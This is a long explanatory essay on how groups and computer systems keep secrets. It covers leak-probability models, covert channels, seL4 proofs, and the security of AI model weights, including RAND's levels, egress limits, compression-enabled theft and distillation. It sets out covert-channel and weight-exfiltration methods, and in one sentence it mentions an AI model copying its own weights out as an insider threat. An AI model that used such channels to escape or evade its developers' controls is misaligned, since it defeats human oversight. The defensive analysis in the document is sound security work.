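A simple model of how long a group can keep a secret adds time to the calculation of whether any of the 133 cardinals would talk. If each of n people independently has the same chance p of leaking in any year, then over t years:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If 100 people know a secret and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak is about 10% in one year and 63% in ten. In this model, the risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so ten people keeping a secret for a century run the same risk as 100 people keeping it for a decade. Cutting the list from 100 people to ten lowers the ten-year risk from 63% to about 10%. This is the reason for dividing secrets into compartments, and for Britain's decision to stop giving officials early economic figures.

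In this model, a secret is less likely to leak if it only has to be kept for a short time. If 1,000 people had known about the raid on Caracas for the 26 days from 8 December to 3 January, the same p would give a 7% chance of a leak. So a government could involve a thousand people in an operation and usually keep it secret, provided that the operation happened soon after they learned of it and that nobody's chance of leaking rose as it approached.

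The physicist David Robert Grimes used a similar model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to argue that large conspiracies would soon come to light. Grimes estimated p from three real scandals: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of faulty forensic evidence. For each, he set p so that the secret had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The lowest value, from the surveillance programme, was about four in a million per person per year.

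Grimes applied that value to popular conspiracy theories. He calculated that if NASA had faked the Moon landings and 411,000 employees had known, the truth would have had a 95% chance of emerging within 3.7 years. To keep the risk of exposure to no more than 5%, a plot could involve at most 2,521 people if it had to last five years, or about 125 if it had to last a century.

Readers soon noticed that Grimes had used the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the number of leaks per year. For a small group the two are nearly equal. But a chance can never exceed one, so his formula limits even an enormous group to an average of one leak a year. With the simple model above and the same p, the Moon hoax would have had a 95% chance of collapsing within about 1.8 years, half his figure. If group members die over time, his formula can also give a falling probability that the secret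 has already come out, which is impossible. The mistake does not undermine the main argument about big conspiracies, and correcting it makes them look even less durable.

The estimates of p are a more serious weakness. All three scandals became public, so Grimes's sample contains only secrets that got out, which tends to make p too high. He also used generous counts of the people involved, including 30,000 for the surveillance programme, which tends to make p too low. His three values differ by a factor of 60, with the FBI case at the top, so there is little sign of a common rate that would apply to other groups. Tuskegee may not belong in the sample, since its researchers had published results in medical journals for decades without the public noticing.

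### Secrets that lasted

Bletchley Park, the British centre that broke German ciphers in the Second World War, is the standard counterexample. About 9,000 people worked there at its peak, but the British public learned little about their work until 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*. If all 9,000 had known the secret for the 29 years after the war, that would be 261,000 person-years. The expected number of leaks would be 261 at a rate of one per thousand person-years, but only about one at Grimes's lowest rate, with a roughly 34% chance of none.

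Many of the staff knew only their own small task, so fewer than 9,000 people were true insiders. Even so, the case shows that thousands of people can keep quiet for decades when they believe in the reason for secrecy, fear prosecution and have nobody offering them money for the story. But John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, still passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

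The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a similar record. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making, and the public first learned of the bomb when the United States used it on Hiroshima. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been giving designs for the bomb to Soviet intelligence. Whether either secret was kept depends on who it was meant to be kept from. A model of leaks to newspapers would count both as kept, even though one of the governments that most wanted the information had it.

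### People are not coins

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, but they share managers, rumours and ideas about what is normal. Deese (2026), in *DOJ seeks to limit soldier's defense over Maduro raid bets*, reported that prosecutors wanted to stop Van Dyke from claiming that betting on military secrets was "common". Prosecutors said that other people's bets were irrelevant unless he had known about them and they had shaped his view of what was allowed. The claim that such betting was common is untested, but if soldiers saw comrades winning money without punishment, one person's bet would have made the next more likely.

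Correlation of this kind can concentrate leaks in a few organisations. Suppose that in one organisation in ten, each of 100 people has a 1% chance of leaking every year because the culture is careless, while in the other nine nobody ever leaks. The average p is still one in a thousand, but the chance that a randomly chosen organisation leaks within ten years is about 10%, compared with 63% if everyone had that average chance and acted independently. The careless organisation will probably leak about ten times in the decade. A historian who found many leaks in one agency could not assume that others were nearly as bad, and an agency with a clean record could not be sure it was one of the safe ones until many years had passed.

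A constant p is also unrealistic. The chance that someone leaks depends on what the secret is worth at the time, to whom, and how likely the person thinks they are to get caught. Van Dyke allegedly knew about the operation for more than three weeks but placed most of his money a few hours before it began, when he could be surest that it would happen. The Supreme Court's staff handle dozens of drafts a year, and the one that reached Politico concerned perhaps the most bitterly contested question in American law. Prediction markets have probably made leaks of military secrets more likely, because a soldier can now profit from a secret without finding a buyer.

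Some leaks do not depend on the number of insiders at all. If the Nobel Institute did suffer a digital intrusion, a single fault exposed the secret however discreet the staff were. One can add this to the model by giving the computers their own yearly chance q of a breach:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ(1 − p)ⁿᵗ

For ten insiders with a p of one in a thousand and a q of 2%, the annual risk is about 3.0%. Halving the number of insiders would lower that only to 2.5%, while halving the risk to the computers would lower it to 2.0%.

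## Computer systems designed to stop leaks

The designer of a computer system controls far more of it than a judge controls of a jury. The designer can choose every component, limit what each program can reach, and erase a program's memory when it finishes, so if a perfect seal is possible anywhere, it should be possible here. Engineers have been trying to build one since the early 1970s, and they have blocked some kinds of channel but not others.

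### The confinement problem

When Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" in 1973, he was thinking about a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A company might, for example, put its payroll through another firm's tax software. Computers of the time could already stop the software from opening the company's other files. It was harder to stop the software from passing the payroll back to its owner, which Lampson called the confinement problem. He listed seven ways a program could do this:

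- keep the data in its own memory until the owner next runs it
- write the data to a permanent file that belongs to the owner
- write the data to a temporary file and let the owner read it before it disappears
- send the owner's program a message through the operating system
- hide the data in the bill for its services
- open and close shared files in a pattern that the owner's program can detect
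- vary how hard it works the machine, so that the owner's program speeds up and slows down

The bill leaks information because the owner has to see a copy. Even the last two digits of a price can carry about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100).

The shared-file method works even if the confined program may only read the files. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program opens a file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing and records whether the attempt fails. Two more files serve as clocks, signaling to each program when the other is ready for the next digit.

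Varying the workload is slower and less reliable, because other programs also affect the machine's speed. But Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would get the message through if the workload had any effect on speed, however small.

His first rule for confining a program was that it must keep nothing from one run to the next. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013) describes a later system, Storage Capsules, that applies a similar rule to a whole operating system. Before the user opens secret files, the system takes a snapshot of the machine and cuts off the network. When the user has finished, it restores the snapshot, which erases anything the operating system stored in the meantime.

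Lampson's next rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This would stop leaks, but he thought it "quite impractical". Programs need the operating system to fetch their data and give them time on the processor, and the last two methods on his list exploit those services. Crowell and colleagues add that a totally isolated program could not output its results.

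He therefore proposed a weaker rule. A confined program may call another program only if the customer trusts that program or the system confines it too. The chain of helpers ends at the supervisor, the core of the operating system. The supervisor serves every program, so it cannot be confined, and the customer has to trust it. The jurors in the Murdaugh trial depended on their clerk in much the same way.

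Lampson argued that engineers could write a trustworthy supervisor because the number of possible channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". They would have to list every channel and block each one. The supervisor can block the shared-file channel, for example, by giving the confined program its own copy of a file whenever someone else wants to write to the original. To block leaks through the bill and the workload, the customer decides in advance what the bill will be and how hard the program may work the machine, and the supervisor makes the program conform by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads.

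The weak point of Lampson's approach is that it depends on a complete list of channels. He conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he treated his own examples as complete for the sake of argument. He showed that designers can block the channels they know about, but not how they can tell whether they have found them all. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting the capacity of the covert channels.

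### Programs can tell the time

Two years later Steven Lipner, in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, singled out time as the hardest part. Any program can estimate the time by reading a clock or counting its own instructions, and can use up time by waiting. Lipner thought designers could close storage channels and channels like the bill without much trouble, but that closing covert channels would slow the machine unreasonably.

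As Crowell and colleagues explain his point, each program would need a private, virtual time that depended only on its own activity, so that a given calculation always appeared to take the same time, however busy the machine was. This is difficult when programs share a processor, and it fails if the user can time the program with a watch.

*PhotoFinish* (2026) explains why removing the clock is not enough to get the same protection. A program can start two tasks at once and have each write to the same place in memory when it finishes. Whichever task finishes last overwrites the other's entry. If the speed of one task depends on what another program has been doing, the remaining entry reveals something about that program even without a clock.

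### Why sharing creates channels

In Lampson's file and workload examples, one program's use of a shared resource changes what a second program can observe, and the second program infers information from that change. One method of searching for such channels, which Crowell and colleagues credit to Kemmerer, therefore begins by listing every shared resource and every operation that programs can perform. The method makes a thorough search more likely but does not guarantee one.

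Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, studied the problem in multilevel systems, which hold data at several levels of classification and serve users with different clearances. When Secret and Top Secret programs share a processor, the most efficient policy is to give processor time to whichever program needs it. But then a Secret program can detect when the Top Secret programs are busy, and hidden code in a Top Secret program can send it messages by alternating between busy and idle.

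The simplest remedy is to give each level fixed time slots and leave the processor idle when a level does not need its slot. A programmer who worked on this problem recalls on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, that closing one such channel would have required this. A colleague had demonstrated a related channel that was about as fast as email for short messages.

Fixed slots stop the leak by leaving a program's spare time unused, which wastes processor time. Giving that time to another program would make the second program's speed depend on the first program's activity. Buying a processor so powerful that no program ever has to wait would also close the channel, but Proctor and Neumann point out that it would leave just as much capacity idle.

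They found a partial solution, because information is allowed to flow upwards from Secret to Top Secret. Top Secret programs can borrow time that Secret programs are not using, provided that the Secret programs cannot tell. If the system needs a moment to take borrowed time back, it must also make Secret programs wait that long for time that nobody has borrowed. Borrowing usually wastes less time than fixed slots, but the added delays can sometimes make it worse.

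Shared resources can also cause inward leaks. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) gives the example of a program that prints cheques and should take instructions only from trusted staff. If the program contains hidden code, an untrusted user can signal to that code through a covert channel and make the program print cheques that nobody approved.

### How fast a leak the Pentagon would accept

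The US Defense Department's standard for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book and first published in 1983, allowed some leakage. The 1985 version, reproduced in *The Rainbow Books*, describes covert channel rates above 100 bits per second as "high" and rates below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system should also be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

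The department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a machine secure if it could leak as fast as it normally displayed text. But the speed of 1980s terminals has little to do with how much damage a leak would cause. Even at one bit per second, a channel could carry about 10,800 characters of plain text a day, or roughly 1,800 words.

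The department tolerated slow channels because it judged that removing them or slowing them further was often impractical. The Orange Book describes many of them as "deeply ingrained in the system design" and warns that slowing them further often slows the machine for its legitimate users. It does not try to prove that a system without covert channels is impossible.

Proctor and Neumann thought the standard was too lenient. They doubted that many security officers worry about how quickly an enemy learns a secret rather than whether the enemy learns it. They also rejected the unstated assumption that if developers find a channel too hard to remove, a spy will find it too hard to use. They accepted slow channels for secrets that would expire before they could leak, such as some battlefield information. But if a single yes-or-no answer would do the damage, the answer has to expire almost at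 once or the channel has to be extremely slow.

### Noise slows a leak

Another way to slow a leak is to add noise, for instance by making a computer's response times vary at random. Suppose each use of a channel carries a 0 or a 1, and noise flips the digit with probability e. Then:

capacity = 1 − H(e) bits per use

H(e) = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H is the binary entropy, which here measures how uncertain the receiver is about whether noise has flipped a digit. With no errors, H is 0 and each use of the channel carries a full bit. When e is 0.5, H is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the received digit gives no information about the one sent.

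Anything short of that leaves the channel open. If noise flips 40% of the digits, H is about 0.971 and the capacity is about 0.029 bits per use. At 100 uses a second, the channel still carries 2.9 bits a second, enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key in about 44 seconds. More noise helps, but only up to a point:

| Digits flipped | Capacity (bits per use) | Time to leak a 128-bit key at 100 uses a second |
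|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.3 seconds |
| 40% | 0.029 | 44 seconds |
| 49% | 0.00029 | 74 minutes |
| 49.9% | 0.0000029 | 5 days |
| 50% | 0 | never |

The message survives random errors because the sender can repeat it, or use a more efficient code that has the same effect. Over many repetitions, the errors tend to cancel out while the signal adds up. In Proctor and Neumann's example, a spy receives a one-bit secret through a channel that delivers one digit about every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of the digits wrong. After about 19 repetitions, or around five hours, the spy can pick the more frequent digit and be 99% confident that it is right.

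A program that performs the same secret calculation thousands of times can accidentally help an eavesdropper who has no accomplice, in much the same way that an accomplice would by repeating a message.

### Separate computers for separate secrets

Proctor and Neumann proposed that designers give each level of classification its own processors, to remove the sharing that creates the channels. In the simplest version, the Secret and Top Secret computers have no electronic connection, so neither can leak to the other. Staff then have to retype data or carry disks between them, and such complicated procedures lead to frequent accidents.

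To avoid this, they sketched a disk drive that several levels could safely share. A Top Secret computer could read Secret files from it, but a Secret computer could not read Top Secret ones. The drive would serve the levels on a fixed schedule. At the end of each period it would return its mechanical arm to a set position, so that the next user could not work out where the last one had been reading. An operator would have to press physical buttons to change the schedule or the division of space, so that hidden code could not change them.

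The design called for a kind of drive that nobody had built, and its designers were not certain that anyone could. They required a manual step whenever somebody released part of a Top Secret file at a lower level, because hidden code could slip extra data into the released part. An agency with hundreds of compartments could not afford a computer for each one, so they suggested grouping compartments that the same people were allowed to read.

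They wrote that they did not accept "the inevitability of covert channels in practical multilevel systems". They were optimistic about what separate machines could achieve, but thought any general-purpose processor shared between levels "seems doomed" to have some covert channels.

### A kernel with a proof

Proctor and Neumann wrote in 1992 that no designer had come close to building a kernel without covert channels for a multilevel system. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which Lampson called the supervisor. The best evidence of progress since then is seL4, a small kernel developed in Australia. Its designers have proved mathematically that it blocks one large class of covert channels.

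The property they proved is a form of non-interference, the condition that what outsiders observe does not depend on the secret. Formally, for every public input p and every pair of possible secrets s and s′:

what outsiders observe with (s, p) = what outsiders observe with (s′, p)

If this holds, the outsiders' observations contain no information about the secret. Adding noise cannot achieve this unless it hides the signal completely. Testing cannot establish that the condition holds, because a tester can compare only a few pairs of secrets, and a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A proof covers all of them, but it does not rule out timing leaks if its mathematical model leaves out time.

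A system can also leak despite a proof if its specification is vague. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* gives the example of a function whose specification requires only that it return a whole number. The number is meant to be random, but a programmer could meet the specification by returning a secret. The seL4 team avoided this problem by specifying exactly what the kernel does wherever a program could observe the result.

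The team proved that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, and that the kernel can protect data from unauthorised reading and alteration. They also proved that it has no storage channels, in which one program changes something the computer stores and another program reads the change. A computer has checked the full set of proofs, which runs to well over a million lines.

These results depend on several assumptions. The proof of confidentiality assumes a scheduler that gives each group of programs a fixed slot in rotation, like the fixed slots that Proctor and Neumann considered wasteful. It covers only the parts of the machine that the kernel tracks. Sillitoe (2026) adds, in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, that nobody has verified the kernel's startup code, that the proofs simplify some of the memory hardware, and that the work on multicore processors is unfinished.

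The proofs confirm Lampson's claim that a trustworthy supervisor is possible, at least for storage channels. They also partly solve the problem of his incomplete list, because engineers no longer have to think of every storage channel separately. Engineers still have to make sure the model includes every place where a program could store something.

### What remains unproved about timing

The seL4 proofs do not cover timing channels because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) notes, they do not represent time. Many timing channels come from caches, small and fast memories in which a processor keeps recently used data. When a secret program runs, its data can push another program's data out of the cache. The other program then takes longer to read some of its own data, and from that delay it can infer which parts of memory the secret program used, without reading any of that program's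 files.

The seL4 researchers developed a defence called time protection. The kernel divides the larger caches between programs so that no two programs use the same space. The smaller caches inside each processor core are harder to divide, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches programs. Clearing takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, so the time taken would also leak information. The kernel therefore always waits for the longest time that clearing could take.

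When the researchers tried this on common x86 and Arm processors, they found components that the kernel could not clear. Engineers at ETH Zürich then added a single instruction for clearing such components to a processor based on RISC-V, an open design. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, the instruction closed all the known channels of this kind on that processor and required only 0.4% more silicon.

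That paper also proves that programs cannot leak information through the timing effects in the model if the kernel accesses only the memory it should and the hardware meets a list of requirements. The proof assumes a single core, and the researchers had not yet shown that seL4's actual code meets the conditions.

The project is still under way. It stopped when its funding ran out and restarted after a German government agency announced new money in January 2025. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, July 2026) asks whether an operating system can isolate programs from each other's timing effects and answers "yes – and no". It can if the hardware has the necessary features, but most modern hardware lacks at least some of them.

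By September the team had abandoned its original plan for the proof, because more than 685 breakages that the changes had caused in existing proofs remained after some repairs. Sison (2026) reported progress with a new approach in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, but the team was still proving the key property for the abstract description of the kernel. It also has to prove that the property holds for the code.

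The proof in progress covers only programs that never communicate. Many useful systems need one-way communication, in which a public program sends data to a secret one and receives none back. If the two share memory, the secret program changes the cache when it reads a message, and the public program can detect the change. Receiving a message can therefore leak information to the sender.

Varun Sethu, a student on the project, closed this channel by having the kernel copy each message into separate memory. This added about 19% to 34% overhead to the handling of each page of memory. Sison says the team is now using new hardware that can clear selected parts of a cache, and adding enough delay to hide how long the clearing takes.

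### Unplugging the machine

Disconnecting a computer from every network removes the routes a distant attacker would normally use. The computer still draws power and emits heat, radio waves and faint sounds, all of which can vary with its calculations. The seL4 timing proof leaves out these signals because exploiting them usually requires a person or device nearby.

The safety of a disconnected machine therefore depends partly on the room around it. Walls, shielding and distance weaken the signals, and removing other electronic devices leaves fewer possible receivers. The same computer could be safe in a guarded building but leak on a shared desk. The Orange Book told agencies to consider the risk from electronic emissions, which the US government calls TEMPEST, separately from its product ratings, based on where they would use the computer.

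Somebody also has to load data into a disconnected machine and take the results away. Lampson would have classed the results, like the bill, as a legitimate channel in which a program can hide a message. AI sandboxes have the same problem. Blocking all output would reduce leaks, but researchers need the results of their tests.

### Are covert channels here to stay?

The pessimists can cite the poor record of attempts to confine programs. Forty years after Lampson's paper, Crowell and colleagues concluded that the confinement problem was "far from solved". Processors have become faster partly by sharing more hardware between programs, and each new shared component is a possible channel for leaks.

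Combining defences can create a leak that checking each one separately would miss. In *Shield Bash*, Ramkrishnan and McCamant (2025) simulated a processor that combined two published protections against different attacks. One disguised how long it took to reach data held elsewhere in the processor. The other brought information about that data into the core, where the first protection did not apply, and this made a new covert channel possible.

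The optimists reply that these failures come from patching shared systems one channel at a time. They argue that designers can remove a whole class of channels at once if they state what the hardware must do and prove the rest. The proof about storage channels is strong evidence that this can work on a real kernel. The evidence on timing channels is weaker. It consists of successful tests on one specialised processor and a proof, and nobody has yet shown that the full system meets the proof's conditions.

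Timing channels cannot yet be fully closed on ordinary computers that several users share. The project page for *Time Protection* itself says that complete protection is not possible on present hardware, and calls timing channels the last "fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems". But not every useful computer has to have them. An organisation with one important secret can keep it on a dedicated machine, as Proctor and Neumann recommended, so that no outsider's program can measure the cache. The organisation would still have to control the machine's physical signals and check any output it lets people take away.

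## Guarding the weights of AI models

A secret is easiest to protect on a machine that nobody else uses. AI developers can rarely protect a model's weights that way, because the model needs them to produce any output and millions of people want its answers.

The weights are also far larger than a verdict or a pope's name. RAND, a US research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, and one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A thief gets a perfect copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. Using the copy is cheap. RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to generate about 750 words. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

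RAND lists five settings in which a developer must protect weights: training, research on finished models, internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations that customers run on their own premises. Researchers, the engineers who maintain the servers, and staff at cloud companies may all be able to reach the files. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

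Developers can protect a model's weights while still letting researchers experiment on it, by giving them software that returns results but offers no way to copy the weights. But in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

### Five levels of security

RAND's team interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to taking over the building by military force. They sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

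| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output |
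| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Storage with no outside network connection, constant response times |

SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all eight is one in 100 million. But if one administrator's password opens four of them, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of stealing it has only four other layers to get through, and the overall chance rises to one in 100,000. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single fault that defeats several safeguards.

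RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It also thought that off-the-shelf products couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence can't settle this, because many of the national security experts told RAND that most such operations they knew of had never become public.

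### Where the laboratories stand

In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised its protections to AI Safety Level 3, its own standard, which does not correspond exactly to RAND's SL3. It described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs.

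Anthropic's security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel methods of attack, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic said that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers. It listed ten controls on its weights, but withheld its caveats about six of them and did not say which six. That may deny attackers useful information, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

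Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its recommended security levels on what a model can do. For models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, it recommends "level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 once models have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 once they can fully replace, at a similar cost, any Google team working on AI capabilities. Google adopted RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures.

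These recommendations are for the whole industry and do not show what Google has achieved. Google may also accept weaker security if it matches what other developers give similar models. This is partly reasonable, since a thief who can steal an equivalent model elsewhere gains little from breaking into Google. But if every laboratory reasons this way, none has a reason to improve first.

### A draft standard for the highest level

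In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, published a preliminary standard for the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Their design disconnects the laboratory's network from all outside networks. Within that network, separate "weight enclaves" hold the weights. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send requests into an enclave, but hardware limits how fast data can come out. Staff have to carry larger amounts of data on encrypted disks. The buildings need shielding against radio emissions, and nobody may bring wireless devices into the protected areas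 or work there alone. Encryption devices from two different manufacturers protect each link between sites, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's device cannot make both fail.

Under these rules, laboratories that spread one training run across distant sites might have to stop, because the sites exchange too much data. Thiergart and colleagues also want features that current AI chips lack and that manufacturers would need years to develop. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

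An isolated network cannot serve the public directly, so the standard is mainly for laboratories whose models do AI research in-house. Thiergart and colleagues expect this research to become more valuable than selling answers to customers. They want laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

In a roadmap updated in May 2026, Anthropic said its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. If both judgments are right, some of the most valuable models will exist for a year or more without the protection the Task Force designed for them.

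The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the building as another kind of insider. Many defences against spies would also hinder such a model, but this version contains no measures designed specifically to stop one.

### The arithmetic of a narrow exit

The output cap in the SL5 design relies on the large size of the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed in 2024 that developers limit egress, meaning data leaving the network, so tightly that even an attacker in full control of the servers could not get the weights out. Such a limit usually can't stop the theft of emails or source code, because they are much smaller.

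The times below are for an attacker who can use the whole connection. The compressed column shows the times if the attacker first shrinks the file a hundredfold. The note is a 3,000-character description of a training method, or 24,000 bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte of weights | The same weights, compressed 100-fold | A 3,000-character note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds | 24 millionths of a second |
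| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 22 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 kilobit a second | 250 years | 2.5 years | 24 seconds |

Copying the weights out over the slowest connection in the table would take centuries, but sending the note would take less than half a minute. Any limit on connection speed strict enough to stop a page of text from leaking would also leave the laboratory unable to work.

The techniques behind AI progress need a different defence from weights, because some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation and researchers carry them in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these techniques. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a technique, as it does for any group of insiders, so the paper's main defence is to divide the knowledge into compartments. At the highest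 security levels, laboratories would also have to restrict travel, remote work and communication, which would hamper the research they were protecting.

Stolen ideas are usually less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and staff to train a model. That is a serious obstacle for a criminal gang but a much smaller one for a rival laboratory or a wealthy state.

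In 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress controls, which limit the rate of outgoing traffic and help security systems spot and block unusual flows. The company hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would probably be caught before copying all the weights, which implies that they were not yet that low. Egress limits were still among its ten listed controls in August 2026. At level 3, Google's framework mentions preventing the removal of data but does not commit the company to a rate limit.

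### How an egress limit can fail

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on how much data can leave the system. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate use, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to it. Their value depends largely on how much data the model has to send out in normal use.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or 5,000 words. That is about 30 kilobytes, so a service with a million such users needs to send about 2.8 megabits a second. An attacker who replaced every answer with pieces of the weights could send out a terabyte in 33 days, but customers would complain at once. Hiding the data in 1% of the output would take about nine years. A service that also sends images, speech or video needs much more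 outgoing bandwidth and gives the attacker more places to hide data.

Brown and colleagues combine these factors in a simple model:

days to steal the weights = compressed size ÷ (output per account per day × accounts the attacker controls × share of output that can carry hidden data)

chance of success = (1 − p)ᵀ

At 1 megabit a second, stealing a terabyte of weights takes 93 days. If the defender has a 1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief has a 39% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights 16-fold cuts the time to 5.8 days and raises the thief's chance to 94%.

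Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress a model more heavily and repair the badly damaged copy later with extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this by compressing Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model, to 1.15 bits per parameter and then retraining it on about 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. Random weights given the same retraining scored no better than chance, so a thief would still need the stolen weights.

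Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but models of this kind normally use 16 bits per parameter, so 1.15 bits is closer to 14-fold. Their evidence for larger models is weaker. A version of Qwen2-7B at 1.52 bits, with much less retraining, scored 48.5% on the same test, compared with 34% for a standard compression method and about 70% for the original model. They based their suggestion that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 might shrink 160-fold on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and had not shown that the restored model would work well. A defender should plan for compression of ten times or more, but the 100-fold column in the table is a pessimistic case.

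Defenders can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary language compresses much better than weights, so a developer could compress its model's answers and then set a tighter limit on outgoing data. In its proposed design, the most capable model would send only a few bits at a time to a weaker model, which would write the full reply for the user.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes combining limits on outgoing data with checks on whether the outgoing text is what the model should have produced. It also recommends that servers send messages only in response to incoming requests. An attacker could still open accounts and send requests, so the developer would also have to verify its customers' identities.

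All these calculations assume that the weights leave through the network. Brown and colleagues exclude a thief who can plug in a USB drive, and RAND warns about less secure copies that an organisation may have left elsewhere. The SL5 design sends large transfers on disks, which creates a physical route and makes the guards who handle the disks insiders.

A limit that only slows the thief also depends on somebody noticing in time. RAND says most intrusions of the kind state hackers carry out go undiscovered for years, in which case 93 days would give little protection. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the hardware cap low enough to work even if nobody detects the attempt.

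At 1 kilobit a second, a thief who compressed the weights 100-fold would need two and a half years to extract them, and by then newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one. The leak would come too late to matter much to a rival company, but someone who wanted the model's help with a biological weapon might not care that it was old.

### What the answers give away

A customer can learn about a model's weights without breaking into anything. A language model chooses each word using scores that its final layer gives to every possible next word, and some services have let customers see some of these scores. In a 2024 experiment cited by Brown and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used public access to recover the exact final layer of two small commercial OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make this harder.

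One layer is only a small part of a model and does not work alone. Still, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that answers can reveal a model's approximate weights or details of its design. It suggests detecting suspicious patterns of questions and limiting the number of questions a customer may ask. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet standard, would set stricter rules for releasing the scores than for releasing ordinary answers.

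Imitation is probably a bigger threat. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The imitator does not obtain the weights and usually ends up with a weaker model, but may not need a better one. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and training on them really improves a model's performance in coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript were 10,000 words long, the collection would be about 600 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a terabyte. An egress limit designed to protect the weights would not stop this, because the transcripts leave as ordinary answers to paying customers.

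Anthropic responds by making the answers less useful for training. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model shortens much of the text between the steps of a task. The company tested these defences by training models on the altered transcripts. The benefit to an imitator fell clearly in coding and hacking tests, but the results in biology were mixed. In August 2026 the newer defence covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described the protection against deliberate evasion as "not yet highly robust".
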